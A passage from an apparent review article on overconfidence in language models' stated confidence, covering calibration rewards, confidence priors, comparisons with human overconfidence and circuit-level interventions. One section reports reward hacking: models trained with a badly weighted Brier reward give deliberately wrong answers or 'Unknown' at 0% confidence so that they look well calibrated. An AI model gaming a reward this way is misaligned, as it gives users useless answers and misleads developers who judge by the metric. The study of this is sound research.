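| Overconfidence-1000 | 67.0 | +18.3 | 0.67 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 66.9 | +3.8 | 0.75 |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 66.8 | +2.4 | 0.82 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 67.7 | −4.2 | 0.83 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 66.8 | +0.5 | 0.85 |

Accuracy after training is nearly the same in every row, so the differences in the gap come from stated confidence. Confidence moved as the theory predicts, with some exceptions, such as the last row. Results on the other question sets and for two other models were broadly similar, although one combination didn't follow the order. On questions that require combining facts, the Brier-based reward still left a gap of 12 points.

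The rewards near the top of the table differ in strength as well as direction. If the true probability is 60%, stating 80% lowers the model's expected reward by 0.005 points under Overconfidence-1000, and stating 40% lowers it by 0.007. Under the Brier-based reward, either error lowers it by 0.04. The 18-point gap may therefore result more from the penalty being weak than from it being smaller for overestimates.

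Correctness-only training cut the gap between confidence and accuracy from 70 to 32 points, but only because accuracy rose; average confidence also went up, from 95% to 99%. In this experiment the model wrote a confidence number after each answer, but the number did not affect the reward. Even when two numbers earn the same reward, chance can make the more common one take over during training, which might explain some of the rise in confidence. The starting model had already been through post-training, so its 95% could have come from an earlier reward model. This experiment is therefore weaker evidence about whether overconfidence requires a reward model than the one that started from a base model.

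Small average gaps can also hide errors on easy and hard problems. After training with the Brier-based reward, the model's overall ECE was just 0.024. But it got 95% of the easy mathematics problems right with an average confidence of 86%, and 31% of the hard ones right with an average confidence of 50%. Moore and Healy found the same pattern in people. The coding agents' overconfidence, by contrast, hardly depended on difficulty.

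### When honesty pays too well

A badly designed calibration reward can train a model to give wrong answers. If the reward is only the negative Brier score, a model that states its true probability p of being right has an expected reward of −p(1 − p). The maximum is zero, and the easiest way to reach it is to give an answer that is certainly wrong and state 0% confidence. When Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct with this reward, its accuracy fell almost to zero.

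Adding the correctness reward fixes the problem unless the Brier penalty is too heavy. With a doubled penalty, an honest model expects

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1)

which is negative whenever p is below 50%. For hard questions, a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would then pay better than a real attempt. On questions with some of the relevant paragraphs removed, the doubled penalty lowered accuracy from 63% to 53% on the easiest third and from 21% to 10% on the hardest third, compared with correctness-only training. On one set of difficult mathematics problems, accuracy collapsed to nearly zero, but on the problems in the table it barely changed.

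The models in these runs sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A model that does this is well calibrated, so a developer who looked only at the ECE would think the training had worked.

### Confidence that starts at the top

Even a well-designed reward acts only on the confidence numbers that the model writes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per mathematics problem from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B before any calibration training. In each model, fewer than 5% of the responses had a confidence below 50%, and wrong answers had high confidence too.

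They prove that such a starting point slows learning. Suppose that a model can write K different confidence values, that it writes value i with probability πᵢ, and that uᵢ is the expected reward for doing so. The learning signal for value i is

πᵢ × (uᵢ − average reward)

where the average is over the values the model writes. A number can have a much better reward than the others and still get almost no signal if the model hardly ever writes it.

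Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time, but states 95% confidence in 99 of every 100 answers and 30% in the other. The expected Brier penalty is 0.633 for stating 95% and 0.21 for stating 30%. The training signal in favor of 30% is how often the model states it, multiplied by how far its penalty falls below the average, which gives 0.01 × (0.628 − 0.21) = 0.004. If the model stated the two numbers equally often, the signal would be 0.5 × (0.421 − 0.21) = 0.106, about 25 times as strong. If the algorithm samples eight answers per question, as in Tan and colleagues' experiments, 92% of batches won't contain a single answer stating 30%.

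Wang and colleagues saw this when they trained Qwen3-8B with the reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The ECE fell, but the AUROC did not rise. The model had shifted its confidence among a few common values, which corrected the average without separating right answers from wrong ones. From one set of mathematics problems to another, its success rate dropped by 39.1%, but its average confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

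Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem 50 times. The experimenters then replace the confidence in each response with

target = 0.5 × (share of the 50 attempts that were right) + 0.5 × (1 if this attempt was right, otherwise 0)

If 20 of the 50 attempts were right, the right ones get a target of 70% and the wrong ones 20%. Across all 50 attempts, the targets average 40%, the true success rate. The experimenters include the same number of responses for each target value, so the model practices writing low numbers as well as high ones. It learns the reasoning only from the correct responses. Starting reinforcement learning from this version of the model improved calibration and discrimination with five different methods, while accuracy stayed similar.

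Fan and colleagues found the same bunching in September 2026. They measured the effective number of confidence values as 1 / Σ pᵥ², where pᵥ is the share of responses with value v. A model that writes 90% half the time and 95% otherwise has an effective number of 2. The effective number was in single digits after three kinds of reinforcement learning, including two that reward calibration. The model's values were already bunched before this training.

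Their method avoids the problem by reserving two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, instead of having the model write a number. The model's confidence is the share of probability that goes to the high token. This share can take any value between 0 and 1, and training can adjust it directly rather than depending on the model to write a better number. The resulting confidences spread over the whole range. But the method trains a token probability to serve as the confidence estimate, so it doesn't fix the percentages that the model writes.

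High starting confidence doesn't always prevent improvement. The model in Tan and colleagues' table started with an average confidence of 95%, yet its AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.82 with the Brier-based reward. The variety of confidence values a model gives at the start may matter more than their average. The algorithm may also matter, because Tan and colleagues left out a normalization step that earlier research had found to bias confidence.

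If almost all of a model's confidence scores bunch at 9 or 10 out of 10, ordinary preference training will have trouble lowering them, even with an unbiased reward model. Overconfidence that persists after this training may therefore come from an earlier stage, with the reward model only failing to correct it.

### Why a cure doesn't identify the cause

PPO-M reduces overconfidence by changing the reward model, but that doesn't show that the reward model caused the overconfidence. A strong enough reward for accurate probabilities can reduce overconfidence whatever its origin. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a new reward removed most of the overconfidence on the main task in a base model that had never been trained with a reward, and the ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.03.

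In the more informative comparison, Leng and colleagues kept the biased reward model and added prompts that asked for confidence. The results show that the bias can push a model's confidence to the top of the scale, but they don't explain why that model's average confidence was about 94% before PPO began, or why a base model's was about 93% with no reward.

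## Do models copy the way people state confidence

If a base model can be this confident without any reward training, its training text is an obvious possible cause. But a model could copy several things from people, and each would produce different evidence.

A language model could copy the confidence levels that people state in its training text. If people who say how sure they are mostly write 90% or 95%, a model trained to predict that text will write those numbers too. Its stated confidence should then resemble the confidence in the text and hardly depend on whether its answer is right.

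A language model may be overconfident because it copies the tone of the text it learned from. Encyclopedias and textbooks state most things without hedging, and a model that has learned to write like them might express the same assurance as a high percentage when a user asks for a probability. If so, its stated confidence should depend on whose writing it is imitating.

Alternatively, a model might learn from people's writing the same misjudgments that make people overconfident. If so, it should be overconfident about the same kinds of question as people are, and by a similar amount. This version makes the clearest predictions about experiments that compare people and models.

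### People and models on the same questions

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, gave people and five models yes-or-no reasoning problems. An algorithm generated the problems, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. People got 66% right and thought they had got 70%. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were about as accurate as people, but all five models overestimated their accuracy by much more, from 20 percentage points for OpenAI's o1 to 60 for GPT-3.5.

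When people gave 100% confidence, they were right 81% of the time, about the same as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. People and models differed at lower confidence. People gave 50% confidence for nearly 35% of their answers, and 54% of those answers were right. For GPT-4o and o1, accuracy fell by about 25 points for every 10-point drop in confidence. At that rate, a model that is right 84% of the time at 100% confidence would be right only about 59% of the time at 90% confidence, and the gap between its confidence and its accuracy would grow from 16 points to 31.

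Sun and colleagues see this as a strong case of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which those who know least are worst at noticing it. A simpler description is that the models use too little of the confidence scale. Their confidence moves in the right direction, but by only 1 point when it should move by 2.5. People's confidence moves by about 2 points when it should move by 1. These errors are nearly opposite, which is some evidence against the idea that models have learned people's misjudgments. That the models' confidence moves in the right direction at all is also some evidence against the idea that they copy numbers without regard to the question, because then accuracy would be the same at every level of confidence.

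Models also had doubts about different questions. The correlation between people's average confidence in a question and the models' was only 0.08.

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) found more mixed results. It compared people with chatbots in five studies, three of which asked them to estimate their total score both before and after the main task. The tasks in those three studies were guessing what 20 quick sketches showed, answering 22 trivia questions, and answering 30 questions about an unnamed university, such as which sports team had the higher grades. The table converts the average scores and estimates into percentages.

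| Task | Who | Right (%) | Gap before (points) | Gap after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | People | 62 | +4 | +2 |
| | ChatGPT | 63 | +4 | +18 |
| | Gemini | 5 | +46 | +67 |
| Trivia | People | 52 | −2 | −8 |
| | ChatGPT | 63 | +15 | +15 |
| | Gemini | 45 | +22 | +30 |
| | Claude Sonnet | 73 | −9 | −5 |
| | Claude Haiku | 60 | +7 | +2 |
| University | People | 52 | +8 | +4 |
| | ChatGPT | 54 | +21 | +22 |
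| | Gemini | 56 | +4 | +12 |
| | Claude Sonnet | 64 | −1 | +3 |
| | Claude Haiku | 47 | +13 | +11 |

Neither the people nor the models saw their results before giving the second estimate, so it tests whether they learned from doing the task without feedback. Claude Haiku's estimates improved in both of its tasks, but people's didn't improve on trivia, where they ended up expecting to do worse than a coin flip. These results don't fit Bittel's claim in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a university news article about the research, that only the humans appeared able to adjust.

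Gemini's estimates got worse every time, and ChatGPT's got much worse on the sketches. A person finishing the sketch game remembers struggling with some of the drawings. A chatbot has its earlier answers in its context, each with the confidence number it gave at the time. If those numbers were too high, a total based on them will be too high as well.

Cash and colleagues conclude that the models' estimates were about as accurate as people's. In 24 comparisons, a model's average error was smaller than people's 13 times, similar 4 times and larger 7 times. Models can be this accurate and still be far more biased than people. Before the trivia round, people were off by 3.5 questions on average and ChatGPT by 3.4. But some people guessed too high and others too low, so their errors almost canceled, while nearly all of ChatGPT's error was overestimation. The average direction of the errors matters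 for the imitation explanation, because a model that learned from a crowd whose errors cancel has no obvious reason to err mostly in one direction.

People and ChatGPT tended to be overconfident about the same sketches, with a correlation of 0.91. This may not be evidence of shared misjudgment, because they also found the same sketches hard (0.87), and anyone whose confidence responds too little to difficulty will be most overconfident about the hardest items. On trivia, people's accuracy on each question did not correlate significantly with any model's, and the correlations in overconfidence were also close to zero.

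### Human debaters

College debaters' predictions about their own rounds are the natural comparison for the models' debate bets. *A Test of Confidence Enhanced Performance* compares such predictions with the results. The debaters predicted more accurately as they gained experience but remained overconfident.

In Prasad and Nguyen's comparison, these human debaters gave themselves about a 65% chance of winning on average, while the models' opening bets averaged 73% in debates between different models. People therefore exceeded 50% by about 15 points, and models by about 23.

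The debaters and the models differ far more in the spread of their predictions than in the average. The standard deviation was 35 points among the debaters and under 8 among the models. Predictions between 0 and 100 with an average of 65 can't have a standard deviation above √(65 × 35), or about 48, so a value of 35 means that many debaters gave themselves very high or very low chances. Knowledge probably explains some of this spread, since college debaters often know how good their opponents are. Still, a model that reproduced the whole range of human predictions would quite often predict that it would lose, and these models hardly ever did.

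People who argue for a side also come to believe in it. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) studied international debating competitions that assign sides at random. Debaters became more confident in the position they had to defend, and they stayed more confident after an hour of argument and even when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger. The models behaved similarly when they placed bets, since they were also assigned sides and stayed too confident after reading the opposing case.

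But models and people can show similar overconfidence without the models having copied it. A person preparing to defend a motion spends most of the time on arguments for it, and similarly, a model's own speeches make up much of the text it processes before it bets. Either could become overconfident for that reason, even if the model had not been trained on anything debaters wrote.

### Easy questions and hard ones

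Moore and Healy found that people overestimate their performance on hard tasks and underestimate it on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. If models show it too, that might look like evidence that they learned it from people.

Like people, language models tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on several sets of questions. On average, the models were 88% confident and 79% right. They were overconfident on logic problems from the Law School Admission Test, where they got 58.6% right. All but the smallest model were underconfident on science trivia and school reading comprehension, where the models did very well.

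However, almost any forecaster whose confidence responds too little to difficulty will show the effect. Let k be the number of points by which average confidence rises when accuracy rises by one point. Confidence minus accuracy then falls by 1 − k points, so the effect appears whenever k is less than 1. A program that prints "80%" after every answer has k = 0. It is 30 points overconfident on questions it gets right half the time and 15 points underconfident on questions it gets right 95% of the time, even though it has learned nothing from people. Michael and colleagues call a statistical effect of this kind the simplest explanation of the pattern in people.

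They also built LifeEval, a test that allows a rough estimate of k. The model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at death, and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true probability. When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated a 34.2% chance on average, but the true figure was 9.6%.

The experimenters measured how fast the gap grows as the questions get harder. Because the models' guesses were nearly as good as possible, this rate is roughly 1 − k. For Claude Haiku 3 it was 0.996, so its confidence barely changed with difficulty. The rate averaged 0.73 for six chat models and 0.17 for five reasoning models, so k was about 0.27 and 0.83. The reasoning models' average confidence was 53.5% against a true 54.2%, so as a group they weren't overconfident on this test.

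That result doesn't rule out copying. A model can calculate a life expectancy, and a model that calculates a probability doesn't need a habitual number. But the result does show that a calculation can replace whatever a model has learned from text about sounding sure.

*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compared three older models with the people in Moore and Healy's experiments, although the models answered different questions. The models' confidence varied less with difficulty than people's did. Claude 3 Sonnet got 90% of high-school biology questions and 29% of expert physics questions right, but its average confidence, estimated from accuracy and ECE, fell only from roughly 90% to 85%.

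Some of this was due to how the models were asked. When Xu and colleagues asked them how many of ten questions they could answer, without having them answer first, Claude's expected calibration error (ECE) on expert physics fell from 0.56 to 0.17. GPT-4o's estimates also became more sensitive to difficulty, but remained less sensitive than people's.

Models may be poor at judging which tasks are hard for them. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which tested models on a graduate economics exam, models recognized the hardest tasks as hard, but their difficulty ratings for the other tasks hardly tracked their success. A model that judges difficulty poorly still has to give some probability for its answer. The hard-easy effect will appear wherever that number comes from, so the effect can't show that the number came from people.

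### The numbers in the training text

The case for copying is stronger for the numbers themselves. Xiong and colleagues found that models mostly chose multiples of five between 80% and 100%. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports the same for a later group of models, with typical values from 90% for Llama 3.1 70B to 100% for GPT-3.5. The models' token probabilities on the same questions were more spread out.

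The models probably learned to give round numbers from people, but round numbers don't have to be high. On LifeEval, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a round number 98.8% of the time and was about four points underconfident, while GPT-4o always gave one and was about five points overconfident. To explain overconfidence as copying, one has to show that the training text contains high numbers in the kinds of cases where models are overconfident.

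Xiong and colleagues cited *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023), which found that some percentages are far more common than others in the Pile, a large public collection of training text. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) adds counts by type of text. The number 100 is very common in newspaper articles, often in quotations from people expressing absolute certainty, while 50 is much more common in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers. The paper argues that such imbalances bias the confidence that models state.

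Counts of how often each number appears in text are weak evidence that models copy the way people state confidence, since most numbers in a newspaper don't express anyone's confidence. If models drew on the overall frequency of numbers, we would also expect them to give 50% much more often than they do.

*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) more usefully compares the models' confidence numbers with the percentages found in text. The models gave 95% most often, although it is an infrequent percentage in text in general. But in Reddit phrases such as "X% sure", the numbers were skewed towards the top, much like the models' own. We should expect this from text prediction, and it is probably the best evidence from text that models copy people's numbers. However, the paper compares only the shapes of the distributions. To tell whether the people on Reddit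 were overconfident, we would also need to know how often they were right.

*Navigating the Grey Area* points out that people often write "100%" to express doubt, as in "I'm not 100% sure". A model that linked "100%" to "sure" but gave too little weight to "not" would learn to treat these expressions of doubt as certainty.

The same study shows that base models pick up such associations. Zhou and colleagues started GPT-3's answers to trivia questions with one of 50 phrases and let the model finish. On average, 47% of answers were right after phrases that expressed doubt, and 40% after phrases that expressed certainty. On one set of questions, accuracy was 42% after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". The researchers suggest this is because, on question-and-answer websites, phrases of certainty tend to occur in questions and phrases of doubt in answers.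 After "I'm certain", the model may therefore be continuing text written by someone who doesn't know the answer.

If people who answer questions online tend to hedge, a model that copied them would hedge as well. GPT-3's base model did use more hedges than strengtheners, which supports the idea that models imitate how people state confidence. But copying these answers would not explain the assured tone of later models, which would have to come from other kinds of text, such as reference works, or from later training.

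Some words in a model's own answers also correlate with the confidence it states. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that across several models, "final answer" tends to accompany higher stated confidence, and "perhaps" and "mistake" lower confidence. These correlations could be reasonable, because a model may write "perhaps" when it has a reason to doubt. But stated confidence also correlates with meaningless repetitions such as "option option", and that is harder to justify as a response to evidence.

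### Tracing confidence to training documents

Counting numbers in text can show that a model's confidence resembles people's, but it can't show that the text produced that confidence. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* tries to trace a model's stated confidence to its training data with a method called TracVC. The method needs models whose training data are public, so the main tests used the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI.

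The model first answers a factual question, then states the probability that its answer is correct. TracVC searches the training data for two sets of documents. One set shares words with the question and answer, and the other shares words with the request for a probability and the model's reply. For each set, TracVC takes the ten best matches from the pretraining text and the ten best from the post-training data.

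TracVC then estimates how much each document influenced the model. For any text, one can compute a gradient, which is the direction in which the model's parameters would have to change to make that text more or less likely. Let g(d) be the gradient for training document d, and g(t) the gradient for the whole exchange, including the question, the answer and the confidence. The influence score is the cosine of the angle between them:

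influence = g(d) · g(t) / ( |g(d)| × |g(t)| )

A score near 1 means that training on the document would push the model in nearly the same direction as training on the exchange, while a score near 0 means the document is irrelevant. To keep the computation manageable, the researchers use only the gradient for the layer that turns tokens into numbers.

Finally, TracVC compares each document about the subject with each document about confidence, and counts which has more influence:

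ratio = pairs won by the subject document / pairs won by the confidence document

A ratio above 1 means that documents about the question's subject usually have more influence than general talk about confidence. For a question about who escaped from Alcatraz, the subject documents would be those about Alcatraz. A ratio below 1 means the opposite. The table shows the overall ratios for five sets of questions. The share in the third column follows from the ratio, ignoring ties.

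| Model | Ratio | Pairs won by subject documents (%) | Ratio without the confidence number |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.78 | 44 | 0.75 |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.42 | 59 | 1.41 |
| OLMo-7B | 1.16 | 54 | 1.17 |

For OLMo2-13B, documents about confidence tend to matter more than documents about the question. The researchers conclude that such a model may learn to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. We would expect this result if models copied numbers or phrases, but the shares aren't far from 50%, and in the other two models the documents about the question tend to matter more.

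The last column is a bigger problem. The researchers repeated the calculation after deleting the confidence number from the exchange, and took the similar ratios as a sign that their method is robust. But if the ratio is about the same with or without the number, we can't learn much from it about why the model wrote 0.95 and not 0.60. The ratio may mostly reflect the wording of the request, because a document containing "probability" and "correct" will resemble a prompt containing those words whatever the model replies.

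The search is also limited because it matches words rather than meanings, so it can miss relevant documents that use different vocabulary. Influence scores for single documents are noisy and sometimes fail to predict the effect of retraining the model without the document. The method therefore counts wins over many pairs, but other ways of combining the scores can give a different result. In OLMo2-13B, for example, the subject documents had the higher average influence even though they lost most of the comparisons.

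The ratio also shows no clear trend with model size or training. OLMo2-13B relies more on confidence documents than OLMo2-7B does, but that is one pair of models, and the two 7-billion-parameter models also differ from each other. Preference training or reinforcement learning raised the ratio in OLMo-7B and in a version of Llama 3, but not in the OLMo2 models. These later stages generally didn't move a ratio across 1, so the researchers suspect that pretraining determines which kind of document has more influence.

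Most importantly for the imitation explanation, the paper doesn't test whether models with lower ratios are more overconfident. A model could learn caution from a document about confidence as easily as it could learn overconfidence.

### Whose voice the model uses

Giving a model different personas is a more direct test for copying. Xu and colleagues asked models to answer as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. The models stated more confidence as experts and less as laymen, but their accuracy stayed about the same. Their stated confidence also followed stereotypes, and was lower for female personas than for others and higher for Asian and middle-aged ones.

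This is good evidence that models imitate how confident different speakers sound. The persona didn't change the information the model had, so if the stated probability reflected the model's own chance of being right, it should have been the same for every persona.

It is less clear that imitation explains the confidence models state when nobody assigns them a persona. Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet tended to become *under*confident when given demographic personas. If these models had learned their overconfidence from ordinary people, we might expect them to keep it when playing one. Perhaps they express more confidence in their usual assistant voice than in the voice they associate with people. Or they may have interpreted the request differently and estimated how well such a person would do on the questions, which would make a lower number reasonable.

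### How a copy could exceed the original

The people in the experiment by Sun and colleagues were overconfident by 4 points. A model that copied them faithfully and knew as much as they did would be overconfident by about the same amount, but the models were overconfident by at least 20 points. If imitation is the explanation, either the people in the training text differ from the people in experiments, or something enlarges the error between the training text and the model's answers.

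The text that models learn from probably differs from the answers people give in experiments. Participants in an experiment have to answer every question, and in the studies by Cash and colleagues they earned a bonus for estimating their scores accurately. People online who aren't sure of an answer often don't post one.

This selection could make a model overconfident even if the people who wrote its training text were not. Suppose that people are 90% sure about half of all questions and 50% sure about the other half, and are right exactly that often. They post answers only when they are 90% sure. Every posted answer states 90% confidence and 90% of them are right, so the text is perfectly calibrated. A model trained on this text knows as much as these people do, but users ask it all the questions, and it writes "90%" each time, as the text does. It is right 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70% of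 the time, so it is overconfident by 20 points because it also answers the questions that people would have skipped.

The error could also grow because a model gives one number where people vary. Suppose 40% of writers say 95%, and the rest are evenly divided among 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%. The average is 77%, but a model that always gives the most common answer will say 95%. This can happen without retraining if experimenters set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks tokens, to zero, as they often do and as Xu and colleagues did. The model then always picks the most probable token, so it can appear much more confident than the average writer it learned from. Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect by concentrating probability on a few answers, and raters who mark down hedges would add to it. The narrow spread of the debate bets fits this account.

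Copying can explain models' overconfidence only if selection makes the numbers in the training text high. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, the most common human answer was 50%, so a model that learned from those people and always gave their most common answer would be less confident than they were.

Models may now be raising people's stated confidence further. In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues showed people a model's answer and let them revise their own. Accuracy rose by about 6 or 7 points, but overconfidence also rose, by 4.2 points when people saw only the answer and by 7.6 when they also saw the model's confidence. Some of what people write after consulting a chatbot will end up in the training text of later models. A recent base model that states very high confidence may therefore have learned it from people who post only when they are sure, from people influenced by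 chatbots, or from the chatbots' own text.

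## Changing the answer, its author or the network's activity

Training text and reward could each teach a model to state high confidence, but that doesn't explain how a trained model arrives at the number it states. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) notes that researchers don't agree on what stated confidence represents or where it comes from. One way to find out is to take a trained model, change one thing, and see whether its stated confidence changes. Researchers have changed the answer, its apparent author, and the activity inside the network.

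### The same answer from the assistant or the user

A chat model reads a conversation as turns from the user and turns from the assistant, which is the model itself. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put the same answer in either the user's turn or the assistant's turn, then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was right. They used the six tuned models from their comparison with base models, and tested all four options of each exam question. The models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in the assistant's turn. The researchers call this ownership bias.

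| Way of asking | Extra confidence in the assistant's answer (points) | ECE: assistant's | ECE: user's | Brier score: assistant's | Brier score: user's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Percentage | 18.1 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Seven phrases, "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.18 |

The effect behind these averages varied widely between models. With percentages, it was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35 points for Qwen3 30B. GPT-5.2 also showed the effect, at 8, 11 and 22 points for the three ways of asking.

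Ownership bias explains only part of the overconfidence. Only one of the four options is right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The totals were about 315% for the assistant's answers and 243% for the user's, or an average excess of 54 and 36 points per option. So about a third of the excess depends on who gave the answer. With P(True), the totals were 198% and 135%, and that share was nearly two thirds. The rest could come from the suggestibility that Wang and Stengel-Eskin propose, in which a model becomes more confident in a claim just because someone has presented it.

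As a simple remedy, the researchers suggest copying the model's answer into a new prompt as if a user had proposed it, and asking for the confidence there. This improved the average scores without any retraining. But three quarters of the answers in this test were wrong, so almost anything that lowers confidence would help. A model that always gave 25% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.19, far better than the 0.35 for percentages after the remedy. Confidence expressed in phrases scored better, mainly because of the two Qwen models. Their Brier scores fell to 0.06, which is only possible if they gave right options much more confidence than wrong ones. The other four models averaged 0.24 with phrases.

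In ordinary use, a model would judge the answer it chose, and these models choose correctly 58% to 83% of the time. Lowering their confidence by the same amount could then make some of them underconfident.

Some extra confidence in one's own answer is also reasonable. If a model usually gets 73% of such questions right, a "B" in its own turn should be about 73% likely to be right. That inference failed here because the experimenters had written the turn, and most of the answers they put there weren't ones the model would have chosen. The gap may therefore be smaller for answers the model actually gave.

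### Trusting itself more or the user less

The gap could mean that models are overconfident in their own answers or that they are less confident in an answer when it comes from a user. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues point out that sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, would have the opposite effect. But people who ask whether an answer is right are often unsure of it, so a model might have learned to give such answers lower probabilities.

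Their data give some support to the second reading. When the same models saw plain text without turns, so that the answer had no clear author, the ECE for percentages was 0.55, closer to the 0.61 for the assistant's answers than to the 0.43 for the user's. For phrases it was 0.45, compared with 0.50 for the assistant's answers and 0.24 for the user's. If models are almost as confident in an answer without an author as in their own, most of the difference comes from models lowering their confidence in answers attributed to the user.

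This is weak evidence, because removing the turns changes the format as well as the author. The two main prompts also differ in wording for percentages and phrases, where the model had to rate "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other.

Another experiment suggests that models give extra weight to their own answers. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) had Gemma 3 12B choose between two latitudes for a city and then choose again, with its earlier answer either visible or hidden. When the model received no advice between the two choices, its confidence in the earlier answer, measured by token probability, stayed the same on average if that answer was hidden but rose by 21 points if it was visible. Over all conditions, the model changed its answer 13% of the time when the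 earlier one was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden.

The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the earlier answer to another model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer about equally often whether it was visible (33%) or hidden (31%). So showing the model an answer wasn't enough to make it keep that answer. However, this control measured how often the model changed the answer, not its stated confidence, and it attributed the answer to another model rather than a user. Models could both favor their own answers and discount users' answers.

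Ownership bias fits both explanations. Reinforcement learning adjusts what the model writes in the assistant's turn, so the model could learn to sound sure specifically in that turn. People also mostly express certainty about their own claims.

### Confidence that hardly depends on the answer

If a model's confidence reflects its chance of being right, it should change when the answer changes. Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, tested this by giving Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B different answers to the same question and comparing the probabilities of each confidence score. Let P and Q be those probabilities after two different answers, and let M be the average of P and Q. The measure of difference is

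JSD = ½ Σ P × log(P / M) + ½ Σ Q × log(Q / M), summed over the possible scores

It is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 0.69 if they don't overlap at all. Most values were close to 0.

The researchers count JSD values up to 0.1 as similar, which is generous. Suppose a model gives the top score 90% of the time after one answer and 60% of the time after another, and the bottom score otherwise. Average confidence differs by 30 points, but the JSD is only 0.06.

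Their other evidence is easier to interpret. When they replaced the answer with meaningless filler tokens, the models still mostly gave high confidence. Across three models and three question sets, the AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.56, so confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

Seo and colleagues conclude that ignoring the answer is a main cause of overconfidence. They trained the models on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same trivia question, with a loss that rewards higher confidence in the right one. Gemma's AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.77 on trivia and from 0.50 to 0.66 on exam questions not used in training. But this training also teaches the model which answers deserve confidence, so the improvement doesn't prove that ignoring the answer was the original problem.

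Ignoring the answer also can't explain why the probability estimates are high, because a model that gives 30% for every answer ignores the answer too.

In the larger Gemma 3 27B, however, confidence clearly depends on the answer. When Kumaran and colleagues replaced the activity for the answer's tokens with an average over other questions, cases of high confidence fell to the lowest confidence category. They could also lower the stated confidence by copying activity from a low-confidence case into the line break right after the answer.

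Gemma 3 seems to compute its confidence at that line break, before anyone has asked for it, and to retrieve it from there later. Preventing the model from attending to the question and answer while it wrote the number made little difference. This may partly explain why Seo and colleagues found that their models attended little to the answer when stating confidence. It doesn't explain why confidence stayed high when the answer was missing. Gemma 3's AUROC was 0.71, so the models probably differ in how much they use the answer.

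### Swapping in the true answer

*Wired for Overconfidence* reports a similar experiment on two small tuned models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a factual question and then stated its confidence from 0 to 99. Whenever the answer was wrong, the experimenters replaced it with the true answer in the assistant's turn, left everything else unchanged, and asked for the model's confidence again.

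They measured the effect with logits, the raw scores that the network gives to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities:

high-number preference = average logit of 70, 75, 80, 85, 90 and 99 − average logit of 0, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30

The true answer raised this preference in some cases, made little difference in others, and lowered it sharply in a third group. The experimenters used only the third group to look for the source of overconfidence.

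A follow-up with Qwen shows that truth had little to do with the drop. When asked about Henry Feilden's occupation, the model had said "architect", and the experimenters tried four alternatives. Over many questions, the preference fell by 8.5 for the true answer (here "politician"), 8.2 for a paraphrase of it ("political leader"), 7.7 for a plausible wrong answer ("priest") and 8.7 for an unrelated phrase of similar length ("board game").

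Contrary to what Seo and colleagues found, confidence in these cases depended heavily on the answer. What mattered was whether the model had given that answer, not whether it was true. This may reflect a mistaken belief about Feilden rather than a fault in how the model states confidence. If the model believes that Feilden was an architect, it should be less confident in "politician". Because the experimenters selected cases in which the true answer lowered confidence, these results don't show how common such cases are.

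### Turning confidence down inside the network

The experimenters then looked for the parts of the network responsible for the drop. The parts are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process the information at each token. For every connection from a part a to a later part b, they calculated

score = (output of a with the wrong answer − output of a with the true answer) × sensitivity of the high-number preference to b's input

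averaging the sensitivity over five steps between the two versions. A connection scores highly if the swap changes what passes through it and that change affects the confidence number.

In Qwen, the top 3,000 of about 528,000 connections alone reproduced at least 70% of the swap's effect, and larger sets reproduced more than 85%. Removing the top 3,000 connections eliminated 74% to 79% of the high-number preference in the two models. The ten highest-ranked parts were largely the same across question sets, so they aren't specific to one kind of question.

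To lower confidence, the experimenters took each of those ten parts and averaged the difference v between its output with the wrong answer and with the true one. Just before the model wrote its confidence, they subtracted a fraction α of that difference:

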